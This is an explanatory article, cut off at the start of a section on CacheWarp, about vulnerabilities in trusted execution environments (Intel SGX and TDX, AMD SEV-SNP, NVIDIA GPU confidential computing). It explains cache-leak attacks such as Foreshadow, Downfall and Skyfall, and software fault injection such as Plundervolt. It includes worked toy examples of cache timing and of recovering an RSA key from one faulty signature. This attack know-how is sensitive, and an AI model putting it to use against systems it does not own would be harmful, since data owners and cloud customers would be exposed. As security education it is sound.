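# Exploitable vulnerabilities in trusted execution environments and GPU confidential computing

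## What hardware isolation promises and who can attack it

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose code and data should stay protected from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Intel and AMD build TEEs into their server processors, NVIDIA has added similar protection to its graphics processors (GPUs), and cloud companies rent out these systems as confidential computing. Encryption already protects data on a disk or a network cable, but a processor has to work on unencrypted values, and whoever controls the machine can ordinarily copy those values out of memory while a program runs. The usual definition of a TEE comes from the Confidential Computing Consortium's industry paper *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), which requires that outsiders cannot view or alter the data in use, or alter the code that works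 on it.

Researchers have broken these protections many times. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, concludes from ten years of such results that users cannot fully trust the technology, but still recommends it as an extra layer of defence. Both judgements can hold because the protection it offers depends on who the attacker is and what access they start with.

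### A model on a rented server

Suppose an insurer rents a GPU server from a cloud company to run a language model over health records. It has paid a lot to fine-tune the model. The cloud company's staff control the server's hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines (VMs). In an ordinary setup, the hypervisor can read and write all of a VM's memory and its registers, which hold the values a processor is currently working on. An employee with administrator rights, or an intruder who had taken over the hypervisor, could therefore copy the model. Cloud companies respond with background checks and access audits, but Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) point out in *AMD SEV-SNP* that these controls do not change the underlying architecture.

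Homomorphic encryption, a purely mathematical alternative, allows computation on data that stays encrypted throughout. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) put its overhead at up to 10,000 times. When they ran Llama 2 on a rented NVIDIA H100 GPU with hardware protection switched on, throughput fell by 4 to 8%. This difference largely explains why people keep using TEEs despite their record of vulnerabilities.

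The design splits the insurer's server into the host and the trusted computing base (TCB). The host consists of the hypervisor, operating system and boot firmware, all of which the cloud company controls and the insurer treats as hostile. The TCB is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. It includes the processor, its firmware (the software built into devices and controllers), its microcode (the updatable layer that controls how a processor executes instructions) and the insurer's own software.

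### Isolation, encryption, measurement, attestation

Isolation means that the hardware checks who may access which memory. AMD's current design uses a Reverse Map Table (RMP), which records who owns each page of memory, usually a block of 4 kilobytes, and what the owner allows. Say the insurer's VM stores a record at its own address 7, which the hypervisor has mapped to physical page 40. The table entry for page 40 then contains the VM's identity, the number 7, and a mark showing that the VM has accepted the page. If the hypervisor later redirects address 7 to page 52, whose entry lacks that mark, the processor raises an exception and the VM can shut itself down. The underlying rule, according to AMD (2020), is that a VM that reads a private page gets either the value it last wrote or an error. The hypervisor still schedules the VM and carries its network and disk traffic, which the VM has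 to encrypt for itself.

Memory encryption protects data that leaves the processor. An engine in the memory controller encrypts everything written to the memory chips and decrypts it when it is read back, using a separate key for each VM that the hypervisor never obtains. Data in the processor's registers and caches (small, fast copies of recently used memory) stays unencrypted, so a flaw that exposes a cache bypasses the encryption. Encryption is also not enough without isolation, because a host that cannot read a page could still replace it with an older encrypted copy.

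The untrusted host loads the program, and these two mechanisms would protect a tampered program just as well as the genuine one, so the chip measures what the host loads. As the host loads the first pages of the VM, AMD's Platform Security Processor (PSP), a separate core on the chip, updates a running fingerprint with each page. A toy version might triple the running total, add the number on the page and keep the last two digits. Pages 5 and 8 then give 5 and then 23. The same pages in reverse order give 8 and then 29, and changing the first page from 5 to 6 gives a final total of 26. The real chip uses SHA-384, a cryptographic hash function, and nobody knows how to build a second program with the same SHA-384 fingerprint. In a typical launch the measurement covers the VM's firmware, the kernel (the core of its operating system), the kernel's settings and the starting state of the processor.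 It does not cover disks that the VM mounts later. If the insurer's model is on such a disk, the measured software has to check it.

Attestation carries the result to the customer. The PSP puts the measurement into a report of about one kilobyte and signs it with the attestation key, a secret whose holder can forge reports for a machine that protects nothing. The insurer runs a program called a verifier, on a computer it trusts, and the verifier works through the report. Asad and colleagues describe the checks for AMD's chips:

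- The signature must lead through a chain of certificates to AMD's root certificate. The verifier should keep its own copy of that root, since an attacker on the network could substitute a false one, and it should look up whether AMD has revoked the chip's certificate.
- The measurement must equal the value that the insurer worked out beforehand from its own copy of the software.
- The launch settings must be acceptable. Debug mode, for instance, has to be off.
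- The firmware and microcode versions must meet a minimum, because older versions may have known holes.
- A field of 64 bytes, which the VM fills in itself, must hold what the verifier expects. A random number that the verifier has just sent rules out an old report. A fingerprint of the VM's encryption key shows that the connection ends inside the measured VM and not at some program in between.

The insurer sends the key that unlocks the model and the records only after these checks. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), a confidential VM without this step does not count as confidential computing, because nothing stops the data from reaching an outdated or misconfigured machine.

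Even when attestation works correctly, a valid report identifies the software without showing whether it is secure, so a vulnerable kernel passes as easily as a sound one. The report also describes the VM only at launch, so a later break-in doesn't change the measurement. In the cloud offerings ANSSI reviewed in 2025, the provider supplied the first code to run inside a confidential VM, often without letting customers inspect it. ANSSI judged it impossible for a customer to verify the whole chain from firmware to application. It found the situation generally better for SGX, which protects much smaller pieces of software.

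### What the products cover

The products differ first in how much they enclose. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect an enclave, a TEE that holds part of one program. Developers have to split the program in two or add a compatibility layer, but the TCB can stay small. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) family and Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect a confidential VM, a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine. Existing software runs in it unchanged, but the customer has to trust an entire operating system. NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing mode (GPU-CC) requires a confidential VM and extends its protection to a GPU. Singh's *SEV-SNP Overview* dates the first AMD processors with SEV to 2017 and the first with SEV-SNP to 2021.

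| Technology | What it protects | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Code and data of an enclave | The rest of the program; GPUs |
| AMD SEV | A VM's memory, against reading by the host | Registers; tampering with memory |
| AMD SEV-ES | The same, plus registers | Tampering with memory, such as restoring old copies |
| AMD SEV-SNP | The same, plus memory integrity against host software | Live attacks on the memory bus; many side channels |
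| Intel TDX | A VM's memory and registers, against the host | Flaws in the VM's own operating system; data on disk, which the customer must encrypt |
| NVIDIA GPU-CC (H100) | Code and data on the GPU; traffic between processor and GPU | Encryption of the GPU's own memory; direct links between GPUs |

AMD's three generations of SEV also make different assumptions about the host. For SEV and SEV-ES, AMD assumed a hypervisor that was "benign but vulnerable", meaning that it might contain bugs but its operator meant no harm. For SEV-SNP, AMD assumes that the hypervisor, boot firmware, device drivers and neighbouring VMs are all malicious and may be working together. A successful attack by a hostile hypervisor therefore breaks the central promise of SEV-SNP, but falls outside what AMD promised for plain SEV.

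The side channels mentioned in the table are observable effects, such as timing or repeated ciphertext, that reveal secret data indirectly. In a cryptographic example from the consortium's 2022 paper, a program processes a secret number bit by bit, doubling a value for every bit and then performing an addition if the bit is 1. If a doubling takes two units of time and an addition one, the secret 1101 takes 11 units and the secret 1000 takes 9. An attacker who times the program learns how many ones the secret contains, and one who can measure the power consumption of each step may be able to recover the whole number. AMD leaves much of this problem to software developers, who can insert dummy additions so that every bit takes equally long.

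By design, none of these products guarantees availability. A cloud company has to be able to regain control of its machine, so AMD guarantees that the hypervisor can stop any VM at any time. The host can also refuse to start the insurer's VM, starve it of processor time, or decline to pass on an attestation report. Without the report, the insurer would withhold its key, so it would lose the service but its data would stay protected. Customers who need continuous service have to arrange it by other means, such as using a second provider.

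Proposals to govern AI through its hardware use governance features, which are chip functions that let an outside party verify, limit or disable the chip's use. These features rely on the same parts because they need evidence that the chip's owner cannot fake. The owner is in the cloud company's position here, since it controls the host and has the chip on its own premises.

### Four attacker positions

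An attacker's position is the access the attacker starts with. The weakest position is network access only, with no account on the machine. Such an attacker might send a malformed request to the insurer's model and exploit a bug in the software that answers it. The TEE doesn't prevent this, because that software runs inside the protected area and the request arrives through its normal interface. The attacker might also exploit a flaw in the login page of the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the server board that lets administrators control the machine over a network even when it is switched off.

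A tenant has an account and its own VM or process on the same physical server as the insurer. It should be able to reach only its own resources, but it shares the processor's caches with the insurer and may learn something about the insurer's work by timing its own memory accesses. A tenant that breaks out of its VM may gain control of the host.

Host control means administrator rights over the hypervisor or the server's operating system, whether the attacker is an employee or an intruder. *Plundervolt* describes how privileged software can, without anyone opening the server, lower the processor's voltage through an undocumented interface until calculations inside an SGX enclave come out wrong.

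An attacker with physical access can break this isolation. AMD's security bulletin *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* acknowledges a report that a privileged attacker with access to the motherboard could compromise both the secrecy and the integrity of SEV-SNP machines. AMD plans no fix because it considers the attack outside its published threat model. But the consortium's 2022 paper expects TEEs to resist basic physical attacks, including monitoring of the memory bus, whereas AMD excludes attacks on that bus while a VM is running. Asad and colleagues argue that the recent physical attacks confirm the exclusion. That is a fair reading of the specification, but it does little for the insurer, who is asked to trust the cloud company to secure the building while distrusting it as operator of the hypervisor. Even so, AMD's current firmware checks at startup whether two addresses lead to the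 same piece of memory, and the attestation report includes the result.

### "Remote" in two senses

Plundervolt also shows how the word "remote" can mislead. TechCentral.ie's headline, *Remote hackers can modify CPU voltage to steal secrets from Intel SGX*, is true in that the attacker can be far away, but the attacker must already have administrator rights on the server. Tom's Hardware's *Plundervolt* more carefully called remote exploitation "hard, but not impossible", since an outsider would have to combine several attacks. An attack is software-reachable if someone can carry it out by running or sending software, without touching the hardware, whether from the network, a tenant's account or the host. A flaw is remotely exploitable, in the strict sense, only if network access alone is enough. A cloud administrator who logs in from another city is remote only in the everyday sense, because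 they start with control of the host.

A flaw that requires administrator rights is usually minor, because an attacker with those rights can already do as they please. The Plundervolt researchers explain in The Daily Swig's *Turn down the dial, ramp up the hacking* that lowering the voltage would be a pointless way for an administrator to attack ordinary software, but that SGX is an exception because it is meant to withstand administrators. In the insurer's case, the adversary is the cloud company, which controls the host from the first day and so already has the access such an attack requires. ANSSI accordingly advises customers not to rely on confidential computing against a provider they consider hostile.

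The same distinction applies to claims about attack surface, meaning the interfaces through which an attacker in a given position can send input or observe behaviour. ANSSI says that confidential computing can reduce the attack surface overall, because it removes the host's software from the TCB, but that the attack surface of the protected workload grows. An operating system ordinarily trusts the machine beneath it to supply the time, the interrupts and some of the randomness it uses to make keys. Reshetova and Bilbao, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, list all of these as inputs that a misbehaving host could falsify. These existing interfaces become part of the workload's attack surface once the host counts as an adversary. An attacker who has only network access cannot use them without first taking over the host.

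## Secrets left in processor caches and buffers, from Foreshadow to Skyfall

Memory encryption does not cover the processor's caches and registers, and the host's programs run on the same processor as the insurer's VM, sometimes on the same core (one of the chip's independent computing units). Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly used software alone to read data that protected programs left in these shared parts. Most of these attacks exploit methods that processors use to run faster, with or without a TEE.

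### How discarded work leaves a trace

A processor needs a few hundred clock cycles to fetch a value from main memory but only one to add two numbers. To avoid idling, a core starts on later instructions before the earlier ones have finished. It may predict which way a branch will go, or compute with a loaded value while it is still checking whether the program may read that value. If the prediction was right and the check succeeds, the core keeps the results. Otherwise it discards them and restores the registers, and the program carries on as if those instructions had never run. Researchers call this transient execution.

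When a core discards transient instructions, it restores the registers but not the caches. Suppose a transient instruction reads a forbidden value, 3, and the next one uses that value to pick a slot in the attacker's eight-slot array. The core loads slot 3 from memory into the cache, then discards both instructions. The attacker's program then times a read of each slot. Slot 3 takes 40 cycles and the other seven take 200, so the forbidden value was 3. A real attack uses 256 slots, one for each possible byte value, and repeats the procedure for each byte.

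The Meltdown attack of January 2018 used this method to read the operating system's memory from an ordinary program on Intel processors. The processor checked whether the program had permission, but instructions that depended on the forbidden value had already run by the time it raised the error.

### Foreshadow

SGX at first seemed safe from Meltdown, which exploits the interval between a forbidden read and the delayed error it causes. When software outside an enclave reads an address inside it, the processor raises no error and substitutes a dummy value with every bit set to 1. In *Foreshadow*, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018) found a way to make the processor skip this substitution.

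The attack exploits the order in which the processor does its checks. Programs use virtual addresses, and the processor looks up the matching physical address in page tables. The operating system writes these tables, even for enclaves, so under SGX the hostile host controls them. Each entry contains the number of a physical page and a bit that indicates whether the page is present in memory. Suppose the attacker's virtual page 7 maps to physical page 90, which belongs to an enclave. In a normal read, the processor finds the entry, checks that the page is present, identifies page 90 as enclave memory and returns the dummy value.

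The attacker then changes the mark to "not present". The lookup now fails before it reaches the SGX check, and the processor prepares to raise an error. But the Intel cores of the time had already sent the number 90 to the first-level (L1) cache, the smallest and fastest one. If that cache held data from page 90, the core passed the data to the waiting instructions. The core discarded those instructions when the error followed a moment later, but by then one slot of the attacker's array was in the cache. Intel calls the flaw L1 Terminal Fault.

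The secret had to be in the L1 cache because the failed lookup stops the request at that cache. If the L1 cache has nothing from page 90, the core doesn't go on to check the larger caches or main memory.

An enclave brings its secrets into the L1 cache whenever it uses them, but a host can also put them there. SGX lets the operating system move enclave pages to ordinary memory in encrypted form and load them back later, and loading a page leaves its decrypted contents in the L1 cache. A host could therefore read an enclave's memory page by page without running the enclave. It could also read the enclave's registers, because the processor saves them in enclave memory whenever an interrupt stops the enclave.

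The attacker has to run code on the same core as the enclave. Van Bulck and colleagues emphasise that the attack assumes nothing about the enclave's code, so careful programming would not have protected it. The attacker does not always need kernel-level access, because an ordinary program can revoke its own access to a page, which causes the operating system to mark the page as not present. Control of the host makes the attack much stronger, because only the host can load arbitrary enclave pages or interrupt the enclave after each instruction.

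Intel's own enclaves were the most valuable targets. One of them, the quoting enclave, uses the attestation key to sign reports for remote verifiers. The machine stores this key on disk, encrypted with a second key that the processor derives only for the quoting enclave. Van Bulck and colleagues read the second key from the L1 cache and used it to decrypt the attestation key. They could then sign valid-looking reports for software that ran outside any enclave. With a key from another Intel enclave, which approves programs for launch, they could also start production enclaves that Intel had never approved.

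Intel's signature scheme at the time increased the damage. To protect owners' privacy, each processor signed as an anonymous member of a large group, so a verifier could not tell which machine had produced a report. An attacker with a single stolen key could therefore sign reports for fake enclaves anywhere in the world until Intel revoked the key. A customer whose own machine had never been attacked might still send secrets to the attacker.

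### The variants for ordinary virtual machines

The researchers reported Foreshadow to Intel in January 2018, and Intel's security team then found two related flaws, together known as Foreshadow-NG. According to Security Boulevard's *New Foreshadow Vulnerabilities Defeat Memory Defenses on Intel CPUs* (2018), these could expose anything in the L1 cache, including data belonging to the operating system and to System Management Mode (SMM), a highly privileged processor mode for the machine's firmware.

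For cloud companies, the variant that affected virtual machines was the more serious one. A VM has its own page tables, and the processor normally translates the addresses in them a second time, using tables the hypervisor controls. When a VM marked a page as not present, the core skipped the second translation too. It searched the L1 cache for the address in the VM's table as though it were a real physical address. A tenant who wrote page number 90 into its own table could read whatever the L1 cache held from physical page 90, even if the page belonged to someone else. Piessens, Silberstein and colleagues, who were part of the Foreshadow team, confirm that VMs could read the memory of other VMs and of the hypervisor. An attacker with only a tenant's account could therefore exploit the flaw, even against victims who weren't using a TEE.

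Operating systems could protect ordinary programs with little overhead by ensuring that page-table entries marked "not present" never contained the number of a real page. This did not protect SGX enclaves, because a hostile host writes those entries itself. Enclaves needed microcode that clears the L1 cache whenever the processor leaves an enclave, and hypervisors began to clear the cache before starting a VM.

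Clearing the cache is not enough when a core runs two threads at once, which Intel calls hyper-threading. The threads share an L1 cache, so one can read the other's data while both are running. Cloud companies had to either turn off the second thread, which reduces throughput, or make sure that two customers never shared a core. For SGX, Intel changed its attestation service to show whether hyper-threading was on, and let each verifier decide whether to accept such a machine. Intel fixed the flaw in hardware in its next generation of server processors, code-named Cascade Lake.

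### Four more leaks on Intel processors

A processor core contains many small storage areas besides the L1 cache, and between 2020 and 2023 researchers extracted SGX secrets through several of them.

SGAxe, published in June 2020 by researchers from the universities of Michigan and Adelaide, leaked data from the line fill buffers, which hold data moving between the L1 cache and the rest of the memory system. Other attacks had done this in 2019, and Intel had responded by having the processor overwrite the buffers whenever it switched between programs. But when the L1 cache runs out of room, it pushes old data out, and on affected processors this data could pass back through the fill buffers. The attacker could wait for the overwriting to finish and then force the victim's data out of the cache and into a cleaned buffer.

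SGAxe read the quoting enclave's secrets in this way and recovered attestation keys from machines with Intel's earlier fixes installed. For enclave owners, the outcome was the same as with Foreshadow two years earlier. Intel issued new microcode and had to replace the attestation keys again.

Load value injection (LVI), which several of the Foreshadow researchers helped to publish in March 2020, reverses the direction of the attack by feeding the attacker's data to the enclave. The attacker first leaves a value in one of the processor's buffers. When the enclave tries to load from its memory, the host makes that load fail or need extra processing, and the core briefly supplies the attacker's value instead of the correct one. If the enclave was loading an address, its next instructions transiently read from a location the attacker chose and leave a trace in the cache. The team also made a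 test enclave encrypt with zeros in place of most of its key material, and from this they recovered the full encryption key.

The fix for this attack slowed programs far more than the fixes for the others. Almost any load in an enclave's code could be a target, so developers had to recompile their programs with a barrier after each vulnerable load. The barrier makes the processor wait for the correct value, which removes much of the benefit of running ahead. In tests, prototype fixes made programs 2 to 19 times slower. Most ordinary software does not use these barriers, because the attack depends on provoking faults inside the victim, which is easy for a host but hard for anyone else.

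ÆPIC Leak (August 2022) exposed enclave data without transient execution. Each core has an interrupt controller, and privileged software can read its registers as if they were memory. Some addresses in the controller's range have no defined contents. On the affected Intel processors, reading them returned old data from the superqueue, a buffer between the second-level and last-level caches. An attacker who controlled the host could therefore read enclave data directly, without measuring timing. The researchers extracted encryption keys, including SGX attestation keys. The affected chips included server processors that Intel had already hardened against Foreshadow.

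Intel corrected ÆPIC Leak with microcode that clears the old data. An operating system can also switch the interrupt controller to a newer mode that closes this range of addresses, with little downside. But as with the page tables, a hostile host would not make the switch, so an enclave depended on the microcode.

Downfall (August 2023), by Daniel Moghimi of Google, exploits the "gather" instruction, which collects values from scattered places in memory. To do this quickly, the core uses an internal buffer for vector registers, which each hold several numbers. Both threads on a core share the buffer, and a gather instruction could transiently pass on what another program had left in it. Many programs encrypt and copy data with vector registers, so the leftover data often included keys. Moghimi recovered encryption keys from another user's program and found that the flaw also crossed VM and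 enclave boundaries.

A tenant who can run code on the victim's core can exploit Downfall without controlling the host. Intel's fix stops the core from passing on gather results before it has verified them, and Intel estimated that some workloads would run up to 50% slower. The slowdown is greatest for scientific and AI software that relies on the gather instruction, and small for programs that rarely use it.

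Intel has issued updates against all of these attacks and has designed newer server processors to withstand them. It withdrew SGX from desktops and laptops with the 11th and 12th generations of its Core processors. SGX remains on servers as Scalable SGX, which *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists with Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP among the technologies for large cloud workloads.

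SGX also remains important to customers who have never written an enclave, because Intel uses an SGX quoting enclave to sign the attestation reports of TDX confidential VMs. A new leak that exposed this enclave's key would let an attacker forge reports for TDX as well.

### Transient Scheduler Attacks on AMD processors

*Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) attributes the repeated shortcomings of the fixes to how vendors check them. Vendors usually confirm that the published attack no longer works, or they reason about the design on paper, which is laborious and error-prone. Neither method reliably finds a second route to the same data. The paper presents a tool that systematically tests whether a processor keeps different programs' data apart. While investigating the results, AMD discovered leaks in its own chips, which Foreshadow had not affected.

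AMD disclosed the Transient Scheduler Attacks (TSA) in July 2025. A core schedules instructions assuming that a load will finish quickly. Sometimes the first attempt delivers the wrong data and the core has to repeat the load, but other instructions may already have received that data. The wrong data slightly changes how long instructions take, and the attacker infers its value from these timings rather than from a trace in the cache, as in Foreshadow. In one variant, TSA-SQ, the data comes from the store queue, where values wait before the core writes them to the cache. In the other, TSA-L1, it comes from the L1 cache.

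AMD's L1 cache delivers wrong data because the core predicts where to look. The cache is divided into sets, each with several places called ways. An address determines the set, but the data may be in any of its ways. Checking every way on each access would take time and energy, so the core predicts the right one from a micro-tag, a short fingerprint of the address. *SKYFALL* explains that this lets the search begin while the core is still translating the virtual address into a physical one. Once the translation arrives, the core compares the full physical address and discards a wrong match.

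A toy example with four-digit addresses shows how a wrong match arises. Suppose the last digit determines the set, and the micro-tag is the last digit of the sum of the other three. A secret at address 4712 is in set 2, and its micro-tag is 2 because 4 + 7 + 1 = 12. The attacker reads its own address 9302, which is also in set 2 and has the same micro-tag because 9 + 3 + 0 = 12. The core predicts that the attacker's data is in the way that holds the secret, and briefly passes the secret to later instructions. The full comparison then fails and the core repeats the load, but those instructions have already started using the secret.

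The main defence is for the operating system or hypervisor to clear the affected structures each time it switches between programs or VMs, which requires new microcode and new software.

In November 2026, more than a year after the disclosure, AMD widened its list of affected processors. It had originally stated that chips based on Zen 5, its more recent core design, were not vulnerable to the two attacks, but now reported that they are affected in a different way. It also added a third flaw, CVE-2026-0004, which the developers of Xen, an open-source hypervisor, call TSA-Fill. This flaw can also expose data in the L1 cache. All three affect the fifth-generation EPYC server processors, code-named Turin.

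The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that Google had already protected VMs from each other and from the host. Within a VM, a program might still read data from other programs or from the kernel until the customer installed a patched operating system and then stopped and restarted the whole VM. A normal reboot is not enough, because the VM has to pick up new information about its processor before the patched kernel will switch on the defence. Google did not tell customers how to check whether their VM had received this information. As of 12 November, Debian, a widely used version of Linux, had fixed the new flaw only in its unstable branch.

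AMD classifies the three flaws as local, difficult to exploit and requiring only low privileges. Google rates them as medium, and neither company has reported any exploitation. An attacker must already be able to run code on the machine, so the flaws are not remotely exploitable in the strict sense. They are more serious for a confidential VM, because the defence relies on the hypervisor to clear leftover data after each switch. In the insurer's case the hypervisor is the suspected attacker, so the processor itself must clear the data fully.

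### Skyfall

A team from ETH Zurich and Google found such a gap and published it in November 2026 as Skyfall. Their attack, which AMD tracks as CVE-2026-40671, combines this omission with a discovery about the micro-tags.

Earlier TSA attacks used collisions between the micro-tags of virtual addresses, the only kind of address that normal software uses. But the processor also fetches some data for its own purposes directly by physical address. *SKYFALL* shows that AMD's cache computes micro-tags for these accesses too, and that they can match the micro-tag of a virtual address. In the toy example, 4712 could be a physical address that no program can refer to. The attacker still needs only an address of its own with the same set and micro-tag to sample data that the processor's rules forbid it to access.

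A confidential VM's registers are data of this kind. A hypervisor pauses and resumes each VM many times a second so that several can share the machine. At each pause, the processor saves the VM's registers to encrypted memory, a protection AMD introduced with SEV-ES. When the VM resumes, the processor decrypts them and loads them back. The unencrypted values pass through the L1 cache, and the processor normally removes the traces afterwards.

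The team found that a hypervisor can interrupt this sequence by making the start of the VM fail. The processor loads part of the saved state into the cache before it detects the failure. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), it then leaves this data there without the usual cleanup. The hypervisor, now running on the same core, reads the data through a colliding address. The attack doesn't depend on a bug in the VM's software, and the hypervisor never obtains or breaks the memory encryption key.

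The researchers recovered saved register values and a disk-encryption key from a test VM protected by SEV-SNP. For the insurer, losing such a key would be almost as bad as losing the model itself, because the cloud company already has the encrypted disk. It could use the key to decrypt the disk on another machine, and later attestation reports would not show that it had done so.

For the demonstration, the team altered the victim's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. A cloud company could not do this unnoticed if the customer checked attestation, because the altered kernel would change the launch measurement. The experiment therefore shows that register contents leak, but not that an attacker can catch a particular secret at the right time in a VM they cannot modify.

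The researchers say that a real attacker could solve this problem with SEV-Step, an existing technique that lets a hypervisor advance a VM in very small steps. The attacker would step through the unmodified kernel until the key reached the registers. This is plausible because a VM with an encrypted disk needs the key whenever it reads from or writes to the disk, which gives the attacker many chances. It would still be slower and less certain than reading the key from a kernel that waits for the attacker. Skyfall can also read a VM's memory, but only to a limited extent, so the registers are the more useful target.

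The team used the same method to recover decrypted microcode patches, which AMD distributes only in encrypted form, and to read protected memory belonging to System Management Mode. The decrypted patches do not harm the insurer directly, but they let researchers and attackers study how AMD's processors work internally and what each patch changes.

Skyfall requires control of the hypervisor, but not changes to the BIOS (the server's startup firmware) or access to the hardware. SEV-SNP already defends against some forms of transient execution, and Asad and colleagues mention barriers that separate guest and host branch predictions. Those barriers affect which instructions the core executes speculatively, but they do not clear data from the L1 cache.

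AMD lists a microcode update for Skyfall dated 12 August 2026, three months before the attack became public. It also planned to send server makers platform firmware, which they use to prepare BIOS updates for their customers. When The Hacker News reported on the attack on 13 November, AMD still listed that delivery as planned for November, with fixes for embedded chips to come later. Delivery alone would not protect anyone, since server makers have to release their own updates and cloud companies then have to install them. Such delays are common. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Intel and AMD published more than 50 advisories on over 200 vulnerabilities that same week, and that fixes for some of these were still pending or unavailable. The insurer cannot install the update on the cloud company's server, but it can set its verifier to require the corrected microcode version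 and withhold the disk key until a report shows it.

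## Computation errors induced by software: Plundervolt, CacheWarp and StackWarp

The attacks from Foreshadow to Skyfall read secrets out of a processor while the protected program ran correctly. An attacker who controls the host can also make the program compute a wrong result, which is called fault injection. Fault injection traditionally required physical access, because attackers disturbed the chip with voltage spikes, extreme temperatures or lasers. Since 2019, researchers have injected faults into Intel's and AMD's TEEs with software alone.

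A single computation error in the right place can reveal a cryptographic key or make a password check succeed. Other errors do less harm. For example, a fault in the insurer's model might give a customer one nonsensical answer.

### Why one wrong signature reveals a key

Plundervolt, CacheWarp and StackWarp all recovered keys for RSA, a widely used signature scheme, with a method that cryptographers have known since the 1990s. An RSA key starts with two secret prime numbers, and the owner publishes their product N. In a toy version, the primes are 11 and 17, so N = 187. A real N has more than 600 digits, and nobody knows how to find its two primes in a practical amount of time. Anyone who found them could sign in the owner's name.

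The public key also contains an exponent, here e = 3. To check a signature, a verifier cubes it, divides the result by 187 and compares the remainder with the message. If the message is 5, the correct signature is 113, because 113³ = 1,442,897, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 187.

Signing with numbers of several hundred digits is slow, so many programs split the work in half, with one half for each prime, which makes signing about four times faster. In the example, the half computed modulo 11 (keeping only the remainder after division by 11) gives 3, and the half computed modulo 17 gives 11. The program then combines them into 113, the only number below 187 that leaves both remainders.

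Suppose an error changes the half computed modulo 11 from 3 to 4. The program combines 4 with the correct other half, 11, and outputs 147. The attacker cubes this and subtracts the message, which gives 147³ − 5 = 3,176,518. This number is a multiple of 17 because the half computed modulo 17 was correct, but it is not a multiple of 11 because the other half was wrong. Its greatest common divisor with 187 is therefore 17, and dividing 187 by 17 gives the other prime. Computers find common divisors quickly even for huge numbers, so the attacker never has to solve the hard problem on which RSA depends.

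Any error works as long as it spoils exactly one half. An attacker who also has the correct signature only needs to subtract: 147 − 113 = 34, which shares the factor 17 with 187. A program can protect itself by verifying each signature before releasing it. The check would catch this error because 147³ leaves a remainder of 141 instead of 5. Some cryptographic libraries do this by default. The Intel library that the researchers attacked did not receive the public key when it signed, so it could not easily run the check.

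### Plundervolt: errors from too little voltage

A processor's power consumption rises with its clock frequency and with the square of its voltage, so lowering the voltage by 10% cuts power by about 19%. But transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage. If the voltage is too low for the frequency, some circuits have not finished when the next clock cycle begins, and the processor stores a wrong result. Manufacturers therefore add a safety margin to the voltage, which many owners want to shrink to reduce power consumption and heat.

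Plundervolt uses an undocumented interface that has existed since Intel's first generation of Core processors and that hobbyists and researchers had already worked out how to use. The interface is older than SGX and had nothing to do with security, but it became a way to attack enclaves once Intel promised that SGX would protect them from administrators.

Six researchers from Birmingham, Graz and Leuven reported the problem to Intel in June 2019. In *Plundervolt*, they fix the processor's frequency, lower the voltage by roughly a tenth to a quarter of a volt just before the enclave runs, and restore it afterwards. The reduction must be large enough to cause errors without freezing the machine. On one processor, a reduction of 130 millivolts produced an error about once in a billion multiplications, 141 millivolts produced one about once in a million, and 161 millivolts crashed the machine.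 Two chips of the same model could need quite different reductions, and a cooler chip tolerated a larger reduction than a warm one.

SGX encrypts enclave data on its way to main memory and detects any later change to it. This defeats Rowhammer, an older software attack that accesses one row of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows (GPU memory is also vulnerable). When SGX detects such a flip, it halts the machine. Plundervolt causes errors inside the processor, before the data is encrypted, so SGX encrypts and authenticates the wrong value without detecting the error.

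Multiplications and the built-in instructions for AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data, gave wrong results, but additions, subtractions and bit shifts did not. The researchers suspect that multiplication is the first operation to run out of time because its signals have to pass through more circuitry. The order of the factors also mattered, as the researchers saw errors in 524,288 × 4 but never in 4 × 524,288.

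In the RSA attack, the researchers first kept the voltage low during the whole signature, which apparently corrupted both halves of the computation and made the result useless. They then used a second thread to restore the voltage a third of the way through, and recovered a 2,048-bit key from a single faulty result. AES encrypts data in ten rounds, and an error in the eighth reveals a lot about the key. The researchers caused an error in that round after about five attempts, and extracting the full AES key took a couple of minutes.

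Code unrelated to cryptography was also vulnerable. Programs often multiply to find an entry in a list. If each entry takes 33 bytes, entry 100 starts 3,300 bytes after the beginning. The researchers wrote a test enclave that used such a list to look up who was allowed to launch software. A faulty multiplication produced a large negative number, so the enclave looked far outside its own memory, where the attacker had placed a forged entry, and accepted it. The attack worked even though the code had no programming errors, but it needed a list of about 530,000 entries because multiplications of small numbers rarely failed before the machine crashed.

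These experiments all used small demonstration enclaves on desktop and laptop processors. The researchers also tried one server processor, which did not support SGX, and the voltage interface had no apparent effect on it. Plundervolt therefore undermined Intel's claims about SGX more clearly than it threatened any particular cloud service.

In December 2019, Intel released updates that lock the voltage to its default setting (The Hacker News, 2019). A BIOS update disables the voltage-control interface, but a hostile host could leave it enabled. A microcode update therefore includes the interface's status in SGX attestation, and Intel's attestation service warns verifiers if the interface is still enabled. Intel also had to issue new attestation keys, as it did after Foreshadow.

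Other fixes would have preserved the feature, but *Plundervolt* explains why they are difficult. The processor could restore the normal voltage whenever it enters an enclave, but voltage changes slowly compared with the processor's speed. Because all cores share one supply, software on another core could also lower the voltage again while the enclave was running. Intel could permit only safe values, but these depend on the individual chip and its frequency, temperature and age. The researchers also warned that other power-management functions might allow similar attacks, and that someone with physical access could send false commands to the separate chip that supplies the voltage.

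### CacheWarp: old values return

CacheWarp, made public in November 2023, works the same way on every vulnerable machine because it misuses a documented instruction, whereas undervolting depends on physical differences between chips.

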